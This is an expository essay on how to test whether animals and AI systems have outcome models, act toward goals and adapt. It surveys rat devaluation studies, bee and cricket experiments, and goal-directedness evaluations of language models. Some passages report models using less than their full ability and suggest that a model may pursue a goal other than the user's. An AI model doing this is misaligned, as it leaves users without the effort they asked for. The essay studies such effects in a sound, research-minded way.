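| Requirement, added to those above it | Possible combinations |
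|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Adaptation requires action generation | 6 |
| Adaptation also requires an outcome model | 5 |
| Action generation also requires an outcome model | 4 |

Miehling and colleagues seem to accept all of these requirements if adaptation is a response to changes in the system's own model. Four combinations then remain, each adding one condition to the one before. A system can meet none of the conditions, have only a model, have a model and act on it, or do all this and adapt. Anything that adapts also meets the other two conditions, so the definition reduces to the single condition that Kenton and colleagues started with. The thermostat, as Miehling and colleagues grade it, fits none of the four combinations.

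If adaptation is instead a response to changes in the world, six combinations remain, and the homeostat is one of them. The theorems about competent agents don't rule out the homeostat, because they cover only agents that cope with changes almost perfectly and without practice. On this reading, the definition could drop action generation without changing which systems count as agents, though the condition would still be useful for describing the thermostat and the planner with the old map. The definition would still need the outcome model, because otherwise the homeostat would count as an agent.

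## Testing the conditions in animals

We can't tell whether an animal has an outcome model just by watching it change its behaviour, as some of the digger wasps did. Edward Thorndike faced this problem in the 1890s, when he shut cats in boxes that they could open by pressing a lever or pulling a string. The cats clawed and bit at everything until they happened to get out, and they escaped faster each time he put them back. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, explains that Thorndike thought success only strengthened the link between being in the box and making the movement. On his view, a cat that reliably pulls the string has not learned that pulling it opens the door.

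Anthony Dickinson, Cecilia Heyes and Bernard Balleine developed a way to test this. In their terms, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on knowledge of what the action causes and on how much the animal values that outcome now. Heyes and Dickinson called these the belief criterion and the desire criterion, so the account resembles Davidson's without requiring language. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes goal-directed action as combining the two kinds of information. For a rat that presses a lever for food, we can write this as

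$$V(\text{press}) = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) \times U(\text{food})$$

where $U$ is what the food is worth to the rat. An experimenter can change either factor and see whether the rat presses less.

### Making the food unattractive

Outcome devaluation changes $U$ and leaves the lever alone. It has three steps:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Alternatively, she lets it eat pellets until it wants no more.
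3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

Suppose one press in ten used to earn a pellet worth 1, so pressing was worth 0.1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the poisoned food as worth −1. A rat that works out the value of pressing from the formula now gets −0.1 and should stop. A rat that only stored the number 0.1 has no reason to change, because nothing bad has ever happened after a press.

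The test has to run without food for the same reason. If each press produced a nauseating pellet, the pellets would punish pressing, and even a rat acting purely from habit would soon press less. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, notes that a test without rewards measures what the animal already remembers, not what it is learning during the test. This problem affects an older experiment by Edward Tolman, in which rats ran a maze for bran mash on nine trials, found less attractive sunflower seed on the tenth, and ran more slowly on the eleventh. They may have been expecting mash, but the worse reward on the tenth trial could also have weakened the habit directly.

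All rats press less once the food stops coming, so the experiment also needs a comparison group. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two foods, one they earned by pressing and one that came regardless of what they did. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food. Both groups had felt sick after eating something familiar, so sickness alone could not explain a difference between them. According to Nelson, the rats had earned only 100 rewards, 50 for single presses and 50 on a schedule that required about nine presses per reward.

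The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Adams and Dickinson got the same result in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session instead of appearing on separate days. They confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. But the rats did not stop pressing altogether, which suggests that habit and knowledge of the outcome can both influence the same behaviour.

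Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. Each of their rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for pellets. After the experimenters paired one of these rewards with a mild toxin, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other. The rats must have represented which action led to which reward, because neither a general loss of appetite nor a stored value for each action can explain this result.

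Devaluation tests whether an animal has an outcome model and uses it. It doesn't test adaptation, because as far as the rat can tell, the lever still does what it did in training. A route planner with an old map would pass a similar test if it stopped planning routes to a destination its driver no longer wanted to reach.

### How pressing becomes a habit

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, one for each press. Making the food unattractive reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewards but not in those with 500. When Adams let them earn the food again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less than the comparison rats, so the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, but their dislike didn't affect their pressing until the food returned.

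Adams's later experiments suggest that habits depend on more than repetition. Some rats made as many presses as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to the food's value if Adams trained them over two days, but became insensitive if he spread the same training over ten days. In another experiment, rats that received hundreds of free pellets also became insensitive, although they had pressed far less than the heavily trained group.

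The reward schedule also affects whether rats pass the devaluation test. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster makes little difference. Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that rats on ratio schedules still passed the test after rats on interval schedules had stopped passing it. This held even when the researchers matched the chance that a press would produce food.

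Other experimenters have often failed to produce habits through longer training. Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive to the value of their rewards however long they trained, perhaps because using two actions and two rewards kept the link between action and outcome noticeable. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats working for alcohol still passed the test after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the opposite order, in which rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but responded to it after sixteen. Training can produce habits in rats, but the number of sessions does not reliably show whether it has.

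The evidence from people is weaker still. In an influential experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys for snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and then could press again. Those with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but those with three days did not. Three later studies failed to replicate this. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tried again with monetary rewards, one of which they devalued by making it cost participants money. They analysed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, and the extra training made no difference.

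### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation changes the other factor in the formula, the connection between the press and the food. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of this connection:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

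Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses. The experimenter can make pressing pointless without changing that chance, by also giving the rat pellets when it doesn't press.

| Arrangement | Chance of food with a press | Chance of food without a press | $\Delta P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Free food (degradation) | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Food only for not pressing (omission) | 0% | 5% | −0.05 |

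A rat that responds to the effects of its presses should press less when food comes without pressing, and less still when pressing prevents food. Either change tests adaptation directly, since the action no longer has the effect it had in training. But passing doesn't prove that the rat has an outcome model, because the Q-learning program would also learn from experience that waiting now brings as much reward as pressing.

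A design with two rewards is more informative. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. The experimenters then gave them free juice, sometimes the kind they were working for and sometimes the other kind. The marmosets worked less when the free juice matched the juice they were earning. This is hard to explain if they had learned only how good each action was, because both kinds of free juice made doing nothing more attractive. The marmosets may have had enough of the matching juice, but working less for it would still require them to know which action produced it, as in a devaluation test.

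Omission can also show that behaviour that looks like an action isn't one. Peter Holland played rats a tone and followed it with food, and the rats began going to the food tray when they heard it, as if to get the food. Blaisdell reports that they learned to do this even when Holland withheld the food every time they approached during the tone. They were responding to a signal regardless of what their response achieved, like the animal that Godfrey-Smith imagined.

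Longer training can also make omission harder to learn. In an experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in 1998, rats pressed two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 from each. The experimenters then added free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever learned to press that lever less than the other, while rats that had earned 360 pressed the two levers about equally.

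An animal might meet one of Dickinson's criteria and fail the other, so some laboratories now test both in the same animals. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports an experiment in which researchers devalued one reward and then let rats choose between two actions. They then retrained the rats, changed the setup so that one action no longer affected whether the rats got its reward, and offered the choice again.

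### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a different kind of test for people in 2011, and other laboratories have since adapted it for rats. In a simple version, the subject chooses between options A and B. A leads to a blue room 70% of the time and a green room otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each room sometimes contains a reward, and the chance of finding one changes gradually.

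The revealing trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the subject thinks both rooms pay 20% of the time. It chooses A, lands in the green room by bad luck, and finds a reward there, which raises its estimate for the green room to 60%. A subject with a model of the task can now calculate

$$V(A) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$$

$$V(B) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

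and should switch to B, because B is the usual way to the green room. A model-free learner that only strengthens rewarded choices should choose A again. If the green room had been empty, their responses would be reversed, with the model-free learner drifting away from A and the learner with a model becoming more inclined to stay with it.

The task tests for an outcome model over hundreds of choices, whereas devaluation usually gives one brief opportunity before the animal discovers that no food is coming. But Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a model-free learner with enough practice could also pass the task. It could treat the place where it last found a reward as a cue, and learn the rule "after a reward in the green room, choose B". It would then switch at the right times without predicting anything. This is a particular worry with rats, which usually need a lot of training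 before they can do the task.

### Bees and crickets

Recent evidence from animals other than mammals includes an experiment on bumblebees. Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bees that a blue artificial flower contained sugar, then put the flower on the ceiling of a small arena. Loukola told Michigan Public in *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that the ceiling was too high for the bees to reach and too low for them to fly. A small polystyrene ball lay on the floor. Almost three-quarters of the bees moved the ball under the flower and climbed onto it.

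Bumblebees like rolling balls, so some might have succeeded by accident. The researchers therefore put up barriers that hid the flower from the ball's starting point, and about 80% of a new group still succeeded. In a third experiment, bees had to roll the ball into one of two compartments after seeing which one contained the flower. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, none of the bees had ever practised the solution.

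The problem may not have been entirely new to the bees. According to the description of *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), some of them had pushed a ball out of the way to reach a reward during training. In the test they still had to move the ball to a useful place and climb it, which is much more than repeating what they had learned. But they may have started the test with a tendency to push balls when they wanted sugar. A devaluation test would help. If the researchers gave the bees bitter sugar outside the arena, a bee that moves the ball to get sugar should then leave the ball alone.

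Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, describes devaluation tests on crickets. Thirsty crickets smelled an odour and then received a drop of water, four times in one day. The next day, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer preferred the odour. Crickets given four pairings a day for three days still preferred it when they weren't thirsty. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have this effect, so the effect depended on spreading the training out, as with Adams's rats.

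Crickets show the same shift, but they had learned that an odour predicts water, not that their own actions would produce it, because the experimenter put the drop to their mouths whatever they did. The bee experiment tests something much closer to an outcome model, though it doesn't change the value of the outcome.

Even basic learning can be hard to reproduce in simpler animals. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that the responses of 18 flatworms to dim ultraviolet light did not increase over five blocks of training in which the light was paired with shocks. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) exposed hungry roundworms to an odour that, according to earlier work, they would come to like less. Some groups strongly avoided the odour afterwards, but others found it more attractive than before.

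### A bacterium that follows a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without learning anything of this kind. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors compare the current concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds ago, and when the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Swims toward higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell drifts toward the source.

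This meets the action-generation condition if the condition is read loosely, and the policy is stateful because it depends on a short memory. The cell has no outcome model, since nothing in it represents where a tumble will take it. Biologists say the cell "adapts" when it resets its receptors to the background level, which lets it keep detecting small changes. This adjusts what the cell senses, but not how it responds when swimming toward a chemical stops being useful. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals it can hardly use as food, much as a rat acting from habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

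Cells can do things that look more like learning. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes small genetic circuits for habituation, in which a response weakens as a stimulus repeats, and for sensitivity to how stimuli are spaced. Habituation doesn't meet the adaptation condition either, because it depends on how often the stimulus comes, not on what the response achieved. Whether the bacterium is still an agent depends on whether agency requires an outcome model, which some critics of the definition dispute.

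### What a failed test shows

An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may not have formed a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating a habit isn't straightforward. Experimenters usually infer one from the absence of an effect, which can have many causes.

The simplest explanation is that the devaluation didn't work. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think this explains many apparent habits in people. Someone who has eaten enough crisps may still want to earn some for later, or may press keys because there is nothing else to do. In their experiment, the participants who looked most habitual tended to be those for whom the devaluation had been least effective, and their reanalysis of data from two earlier studies showed the same pattern.

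Experimenters can check whether rats still want a food by watching how often they visit the food tray. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their food visited the tray only 39% as often as they had at baseline, compared with 109% for rats without one. The rats that had received amphetamine kept pressing the lever even though they no longer wanted the food, so habit is a good explanation for their behaviour.

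A rat may also need to find out that it no longer likes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight were made sick with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight six hours later, too late to link the sickness with the sugar. The next day, the rats made sick immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In a second experiment, letting rats that had been made sick taste the sugar again before the test reduced the first action too.

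So the rats had been pursuing sugar based on outdated information about how much they would enjoy it, not acting out of habit. Adams published the first failures to find a devaluation effect in 1980. Blaisdell thinks they happened because the rats had not tasted the food again, while Nelson suggests that the amount or type of training may have made those rats act out of habit. The failures alone don't show which explanation is right. Rescorla later found devaluation effects without a second taste, so the need for one seems to depend on the action and the equipment.

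Devaluing the same food in different ways can also give different results. Some rats approach a lever that signals food instead of going to the food cup. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that after long training, these rats responded less to the lever when they were full but not when the food had made them ill.

An animal may also fail a test because it tries a different way of reaching the goal. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees can solve problems on the fly* reports that some of the bees that were counted as failing had ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower directly. These bees did fairly well by the criterion of persistence and plasticity.

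### Does a creature of habit stop being an agent?

A rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times may no longer be pressing it for the food. If agency requires an outcome model, it seems to follow, absurdly, that the rat gradually stops being an agent as it gets better at pressing the lever, and that people lose their agency on their usual commute to work.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the conditions are about what a system can do. Nelson found that heavily trained rats responded to the value of their food again when he changed the schedule or the size of the reward. The rats still had the knowledge and used it once their routine was disrupted. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe some experiments in which people acted from habit when they had to respond quickly but took the outcome into account when they had more time. An agent uses both sensibly if it relies on habits most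 of the time and on its outcome model when something changes.

Accounts differ on whether the habitual press is itself an action. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes a standard distinction that classes some learned instrumental behaviours as mere responses, because associations are enough to explain them. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* instead treats habit as one way for an agent to control its behaviour, since the animal acquired the habit by learning what the behaviour led to. The habitual press also counts as an action under Butlin's criterion and according to Ashton and Franklin. The rat does seem to be acting, because it adapts once the bad food arrives, though later than it would have if it had been thinking about food.

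An animal with only habits would fail every devaluation test, however much time it had and however well it knew that the food was bad, so the three-condition definition would exclude it along with the homeostat. The laboratory rat is not such an animal, because it passes the test after moderate training.

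## Testing the conditions in AI systems

AI systems are in some ways easier to experiment on than rats. A researcher can copy one exactly, give each copy a different history, and read or change any number inside it. But a language model has been trained on descriptions of many experiments and how people and animals behaved in them, so it may produce the expected result for reasons that would never apply to a rat.

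### Does assuming an objective improve prediction?

Some tests for action generation turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The tester predicts a system's behaviour twice, once assuming that it pursues an objective and once without that assumption, and compares the predictions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied this idea to a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An "agent" description names a balloon and predicts that the triangle will take the shortest route to it, apart from some mistakes. A "device" description is a list of reflexes, which predicts each move from the previous move and whatever is on the square ahead. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent descriptions together gave to the observed path, and $M_d$ the same for the device descriptions. Starting from even odds,

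$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

| Path | Odds |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon is still strong evidence that it is an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. The random path fitted neither an agent nor a device, but the calculation allows only those two options and classifies the triangle as a device.

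The main confound is the tester's choice of descriptions, which can change whether a system counts as an agent. In another run, the triangle moved towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It counted as a device if the agent descriptions allowed only one goal per path, but as an agent if they allowed the goal to change.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the verdict with a score. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes towards it or away from it. For each possible success rate, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. They then find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract the accuracy of a coin toss. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, the score is

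$$p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) - \ln \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If it does so with probability $p = 0.8$, it scores $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$, and with $p = 0.5$ it scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental.

The stiff-legged mouse, which always veers right, scores zero here because it goes towards the cheese only half the time. But if the cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, it scores 0.37, more than a mouse that really follows the cheese with 80% reliability. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations in which the tester observes the system, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from apparent ones.

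They also tested the measure on a program that crossed a grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the program's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, although the program still played perfectly. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing a goal.

This measure is difficult to apply to language models. A policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the tester treats the policy's own actions as its goal, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at its own text would reveal little. The tester has to choose some effect of the text, such as a booked ticket, and be able to run other policies in the same environment for comparison.

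### Separating effort from ability

A system that tries hard but plans badly can look much like one that isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its own ability a model uses:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

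In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a typical error of 10%. A separate task tests how well the model can measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. A simulated builder with the same measuring errors then always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75, because its gain of 1.5 cm over random towers is three quarters of the simulated builder's 2 cm gain.

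The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its abilities.

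These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, but it has confounds. A model might measure well without seeing how measuring helps with the tower, although the transcripts suggest this was rare. Training may also have given the models competing goals, such as keeping answers short. In that case, a low score would mean the model didn't fully pursue the user's goal, though it may have been pursuing another.

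Persistence is another possible sign of effort. Everitt and colleagues knocked down a tower while the model was building it and recorded whether the model started again. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time. Neither test is conclusive, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, which looks like persistence, and a model should drop its goal when the user changes her mind.

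### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, whereas a model that merely tended to move right, for example, would have done worse on some versions.

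In mazes with a locked door and a key, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model's behaviour is good evidence of action towards an objective, but its moves towards a key it didn't need show that the user's goal wasn't the only influence on its actions.

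### Reading a model's activations

Researchers who look for an outcome model inside a neural network usually start by training a probe, a small program that reads some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They then edit the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match the edit.

The best-known early example is a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 they reported that they could read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and that editing this internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. But the representation isn't an outcome model, because it doesn't include what a move would do.

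In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with no model of the game built in. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The researchers could predict from the network's activations which way it would later push a box off a given square, and editing those activations could make it carry out a different plan. This is good evidence that a network can acquire something like an outcome model without anyone designing one, though in a very small environment.

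Arghal and colleagues looked for similar representations in their language model. Their best probe identified the contents of a square about 70% of the time, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe reconstructed. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

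That conclusion needs more support. If the model were acting on the reconstructed map, the map should predict its moves better than the real maze does, but on average the map predicted them slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but some improvement was inevitable because more moves count as correct when there are more possible goals.

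They also used a probe to try to read the model's plan. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among four directions. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in a straight line. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to read, but plans of five or more moves were harder.

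A probe can also compute some of the information it seems to read from the network. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. In the maze study, a simple linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares on the 11 by 11 grids, while a more powerful one identified 75.7%. This might mean that the network stores the map in a complicated form, or that the powerful probe reconstructs part of it. When probing for plans, Arghal and colleagues checked for this problem by varying the size of the probe. The largest did no better overall than a medium-sized one, which counts against the idea that the probe was solving the maze.

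### Editing activations, and a danger of circularity

Editing a model's activations should show whether it uses the information a probe reads from them. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Editing one layer at the places where their probes had worked didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the model's answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to showing it a different maze, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map the probe found to choose its moves.

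Richens and colleagues warn that the usual argument from successful edits to world models risks being circular. Researchers edit a network's representation, find that it acts sensibly for the edited world, and conclude that it has a world model. But Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that cope with announced changes implies that expecting sensible behaviour after every such change amounts to assuming that the network already has a causal model.

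The warning applies mainly to researchers who treat consistent behaviour as a precondition for finding a model. An experiment that could fail is still informative, and the single-layer edits in the maze study did fail. A bigger problem is that many edits change only the represented state. If someone changes a thermostat's reading from 18 to 22 degrees, the boiler switches off, which shows that the thermostat uses the reading but not that it represents what boilers do. A better experiment would leave the represented state alone and edit the network's representation of what an action does. In the maze, that might mean finding where the network represents that the key opens the door and reversing that representation.

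### Are language models limited to association?

Miehling and colleagues graded language models at Pearl's level of association, but the maze results suggest that this is too low. A model that fetches a key before heading for a locked door has to relate getting the key to what it can do afterwards, which looks like the level of intervention. The prompt explained the symbols for the key and the door, so the model could not have learned this particular maze from experience.

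An associative explanation is still possible, because keys open doors in many stories and games, and the model's tendency to go for useless keys suggests that this association affects it. A tester could check by telling the model that the key locks the door permanently. The model would then avoid the key if it represents what the key does, but would still go for it if it relies on the association.

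*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which even GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a language model's training data may include descriptions of published tasks, so testers should reword the tasks or invent new ones.

None of this shows whether a model reaches the counterfactual level, because it can find a way through a maze without working out how an earlier attempt would have gone by another route. To check this, a tester could let the model fail in a maze where something unusual happens, such as a door jamming once, and then ask whether another route would have succeeded on that occasion. The answer should take the jammed door into account, as the answer about the heater took the guests into account.

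### Changing what an action does

To test adaptation, an experimenter has to change the effect of an action. With an AI system, she can change it for some copies and not others, and independently choose which copies to tell that it has changed.

| | The system hears of a change | The system hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The effect changes | Tests whether it can apply the news | Tests whether it notices and adjusts |
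| The effect stays the same | Tests whether it checks a false report | Comparison group |

Recovery is easiest to interpret as a share of what the system could regain:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{old habit}}}{V_{\text{target}} - V_{\text{old habit}}}$$

Each $V$ is an average score after the change. Suppose the cheese moves from the mouse's right to its left. A mouse that still always goes right now succeeds 30% of the time, the best policy succeeds 70% of the time, and the mouse that repeats its successes succeeds 58% of the time. Comparing this last mouse with the best policy shows how well it performs. It recovers 0.28 of a possible 0.40, or 70%. To see whether its earlier experience lowers its score, we can compare it with a fresh copy that has only ever known the new arrangement. That copy would also succeed 58% of the time, so by this measure the mouse recovers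 completely.

Tests of language models need a further control because, as Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, the models may respond to irrelevant features of a prompt. Ward is more inclined to attribute agency to systems that adapt robustly in many environments. The experimenter should therefore reword the prompt for some copies without changing any effects. If those copies change their behaviour as much as the others, the system isn't adapting.

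*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems pass their input on essentially unaltered, Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule, and Class III systems have rules that change with their own activity. Only Class III systems could be agents. This test would be useful for systems that nobody can safely experiment on, but a system's rules could change without improving its performance, so passing wouldn't show adaptation in the sense that Miehling and colleagues require.

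### Experiments on changed states and unknown rules

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) reports a large experiment that changed the information models had about a situation instead of the effects of their actions. The models chose among six responses, such as picking option A, vetoing a plan or deferring. Jia changed a decisive piece of information, such as a reason or an earlier commitment, and fixed the correct response in advance without showing it to the model. Other changes were irrelevant and should not have affected the response. The score is the share of decisive changes that led to the correct response minus the share of irrelevant changes that needlessly altered the response.

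In one set of trials, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 responded correctly 99.8% of the time with the decisive information and 3.7% of the time without it. The score also helps predict success at a practical task. Jia gave six models 300 software bug reports and checked whether they could identify the file to fix within three guesses. Adding the score to other predictors, including the model's confidence, raised the prediction's accuracy from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

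When one control gave the models only the decisive information, two newer models responded correctly every time. But this information included the code for the correct action, so the models only had to read it. When Jia substituted information from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. The models' responses therefore depended on the decisive information, but often regardless of whether it applied to the case.

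Jia doesn't claim that the results show agency. They don't show adaptation either, because the effect of each response stays the same even though the information changes from case to case. The chess network would do well on a similar test, since it responds to each new position, but it doesn't adapt.

Games with unknown rules are closer to what the condition requires. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players small games without instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. Doing well requires learning the effects of actions from experience. But a player who is new to the controls has no habits to overcome, so a high score wouldn't by itself show that the player would notice if a familiar control stopped working. Switching two controls halfway through a game would test that.

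Arghal and colleagues report that language-model agents, including the leading models they tried, did poorly in partly visible mazes and often revisited the same locations. They avoided such mazes in their main experiment because they couldn't tell whether the agents failed because they lacked ability or because they weren't pursuing the goal. An experiment on unannounced changes would have the same problem, which is another reason to compare each system with a fresh copy of itself.

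Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Schulz's group that came closer to testing the link between actions and outcomes. It used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment resembles those in which rats got food whatever they did. The result shows that the link had a lasting effect on learning, but the copies needn't have represented the link, since rewards unrelated to actions might simply have made later training less effective.

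### Outcome devaluation for machines

Neuroscientists have used outcome devaluation with computational models of the brain, including one that Mannella and colleagues published in 2016. For agents built on language models, Schulz and Scheuber set out a detailed design for an outcome devaluation test but don't report having carried it out.

In one design, two identical copies of an agent earn rewards by responding to cues, but one copy gets much more training than the other. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. The agent gets no feedback in the final test, just as rats get no food in their test.

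An agent that keeps responding might not know which response leads to which outcome, or it might know but respond out of habit. Schulz and Scheuber propose these as rival explanations of compulsive behaviour in people and derive different predictions from them.

| Test | Poor knowledge of outcomes | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agent for longer | Makes little difference | Needed before the agent ignores the devaluation |
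| Test which response earns which outcome | Agent does badly | Agent does well |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Agent still ignores the devaluation | Agent takes the devaluation into account again |

The distinction is just as useful for testing agency, because an agent with poor knowledge of outcomes has a weak outcome model, while one with an excessive habit has a model but isn't using it. An experimenter can silence a pathway only if they can tell the habit and the outcome model apart. The simulated agent in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) would be a convenient subject, because its goal-directed controller is a separate component that uses a language model with fixed weights to predict the consequences of each action.

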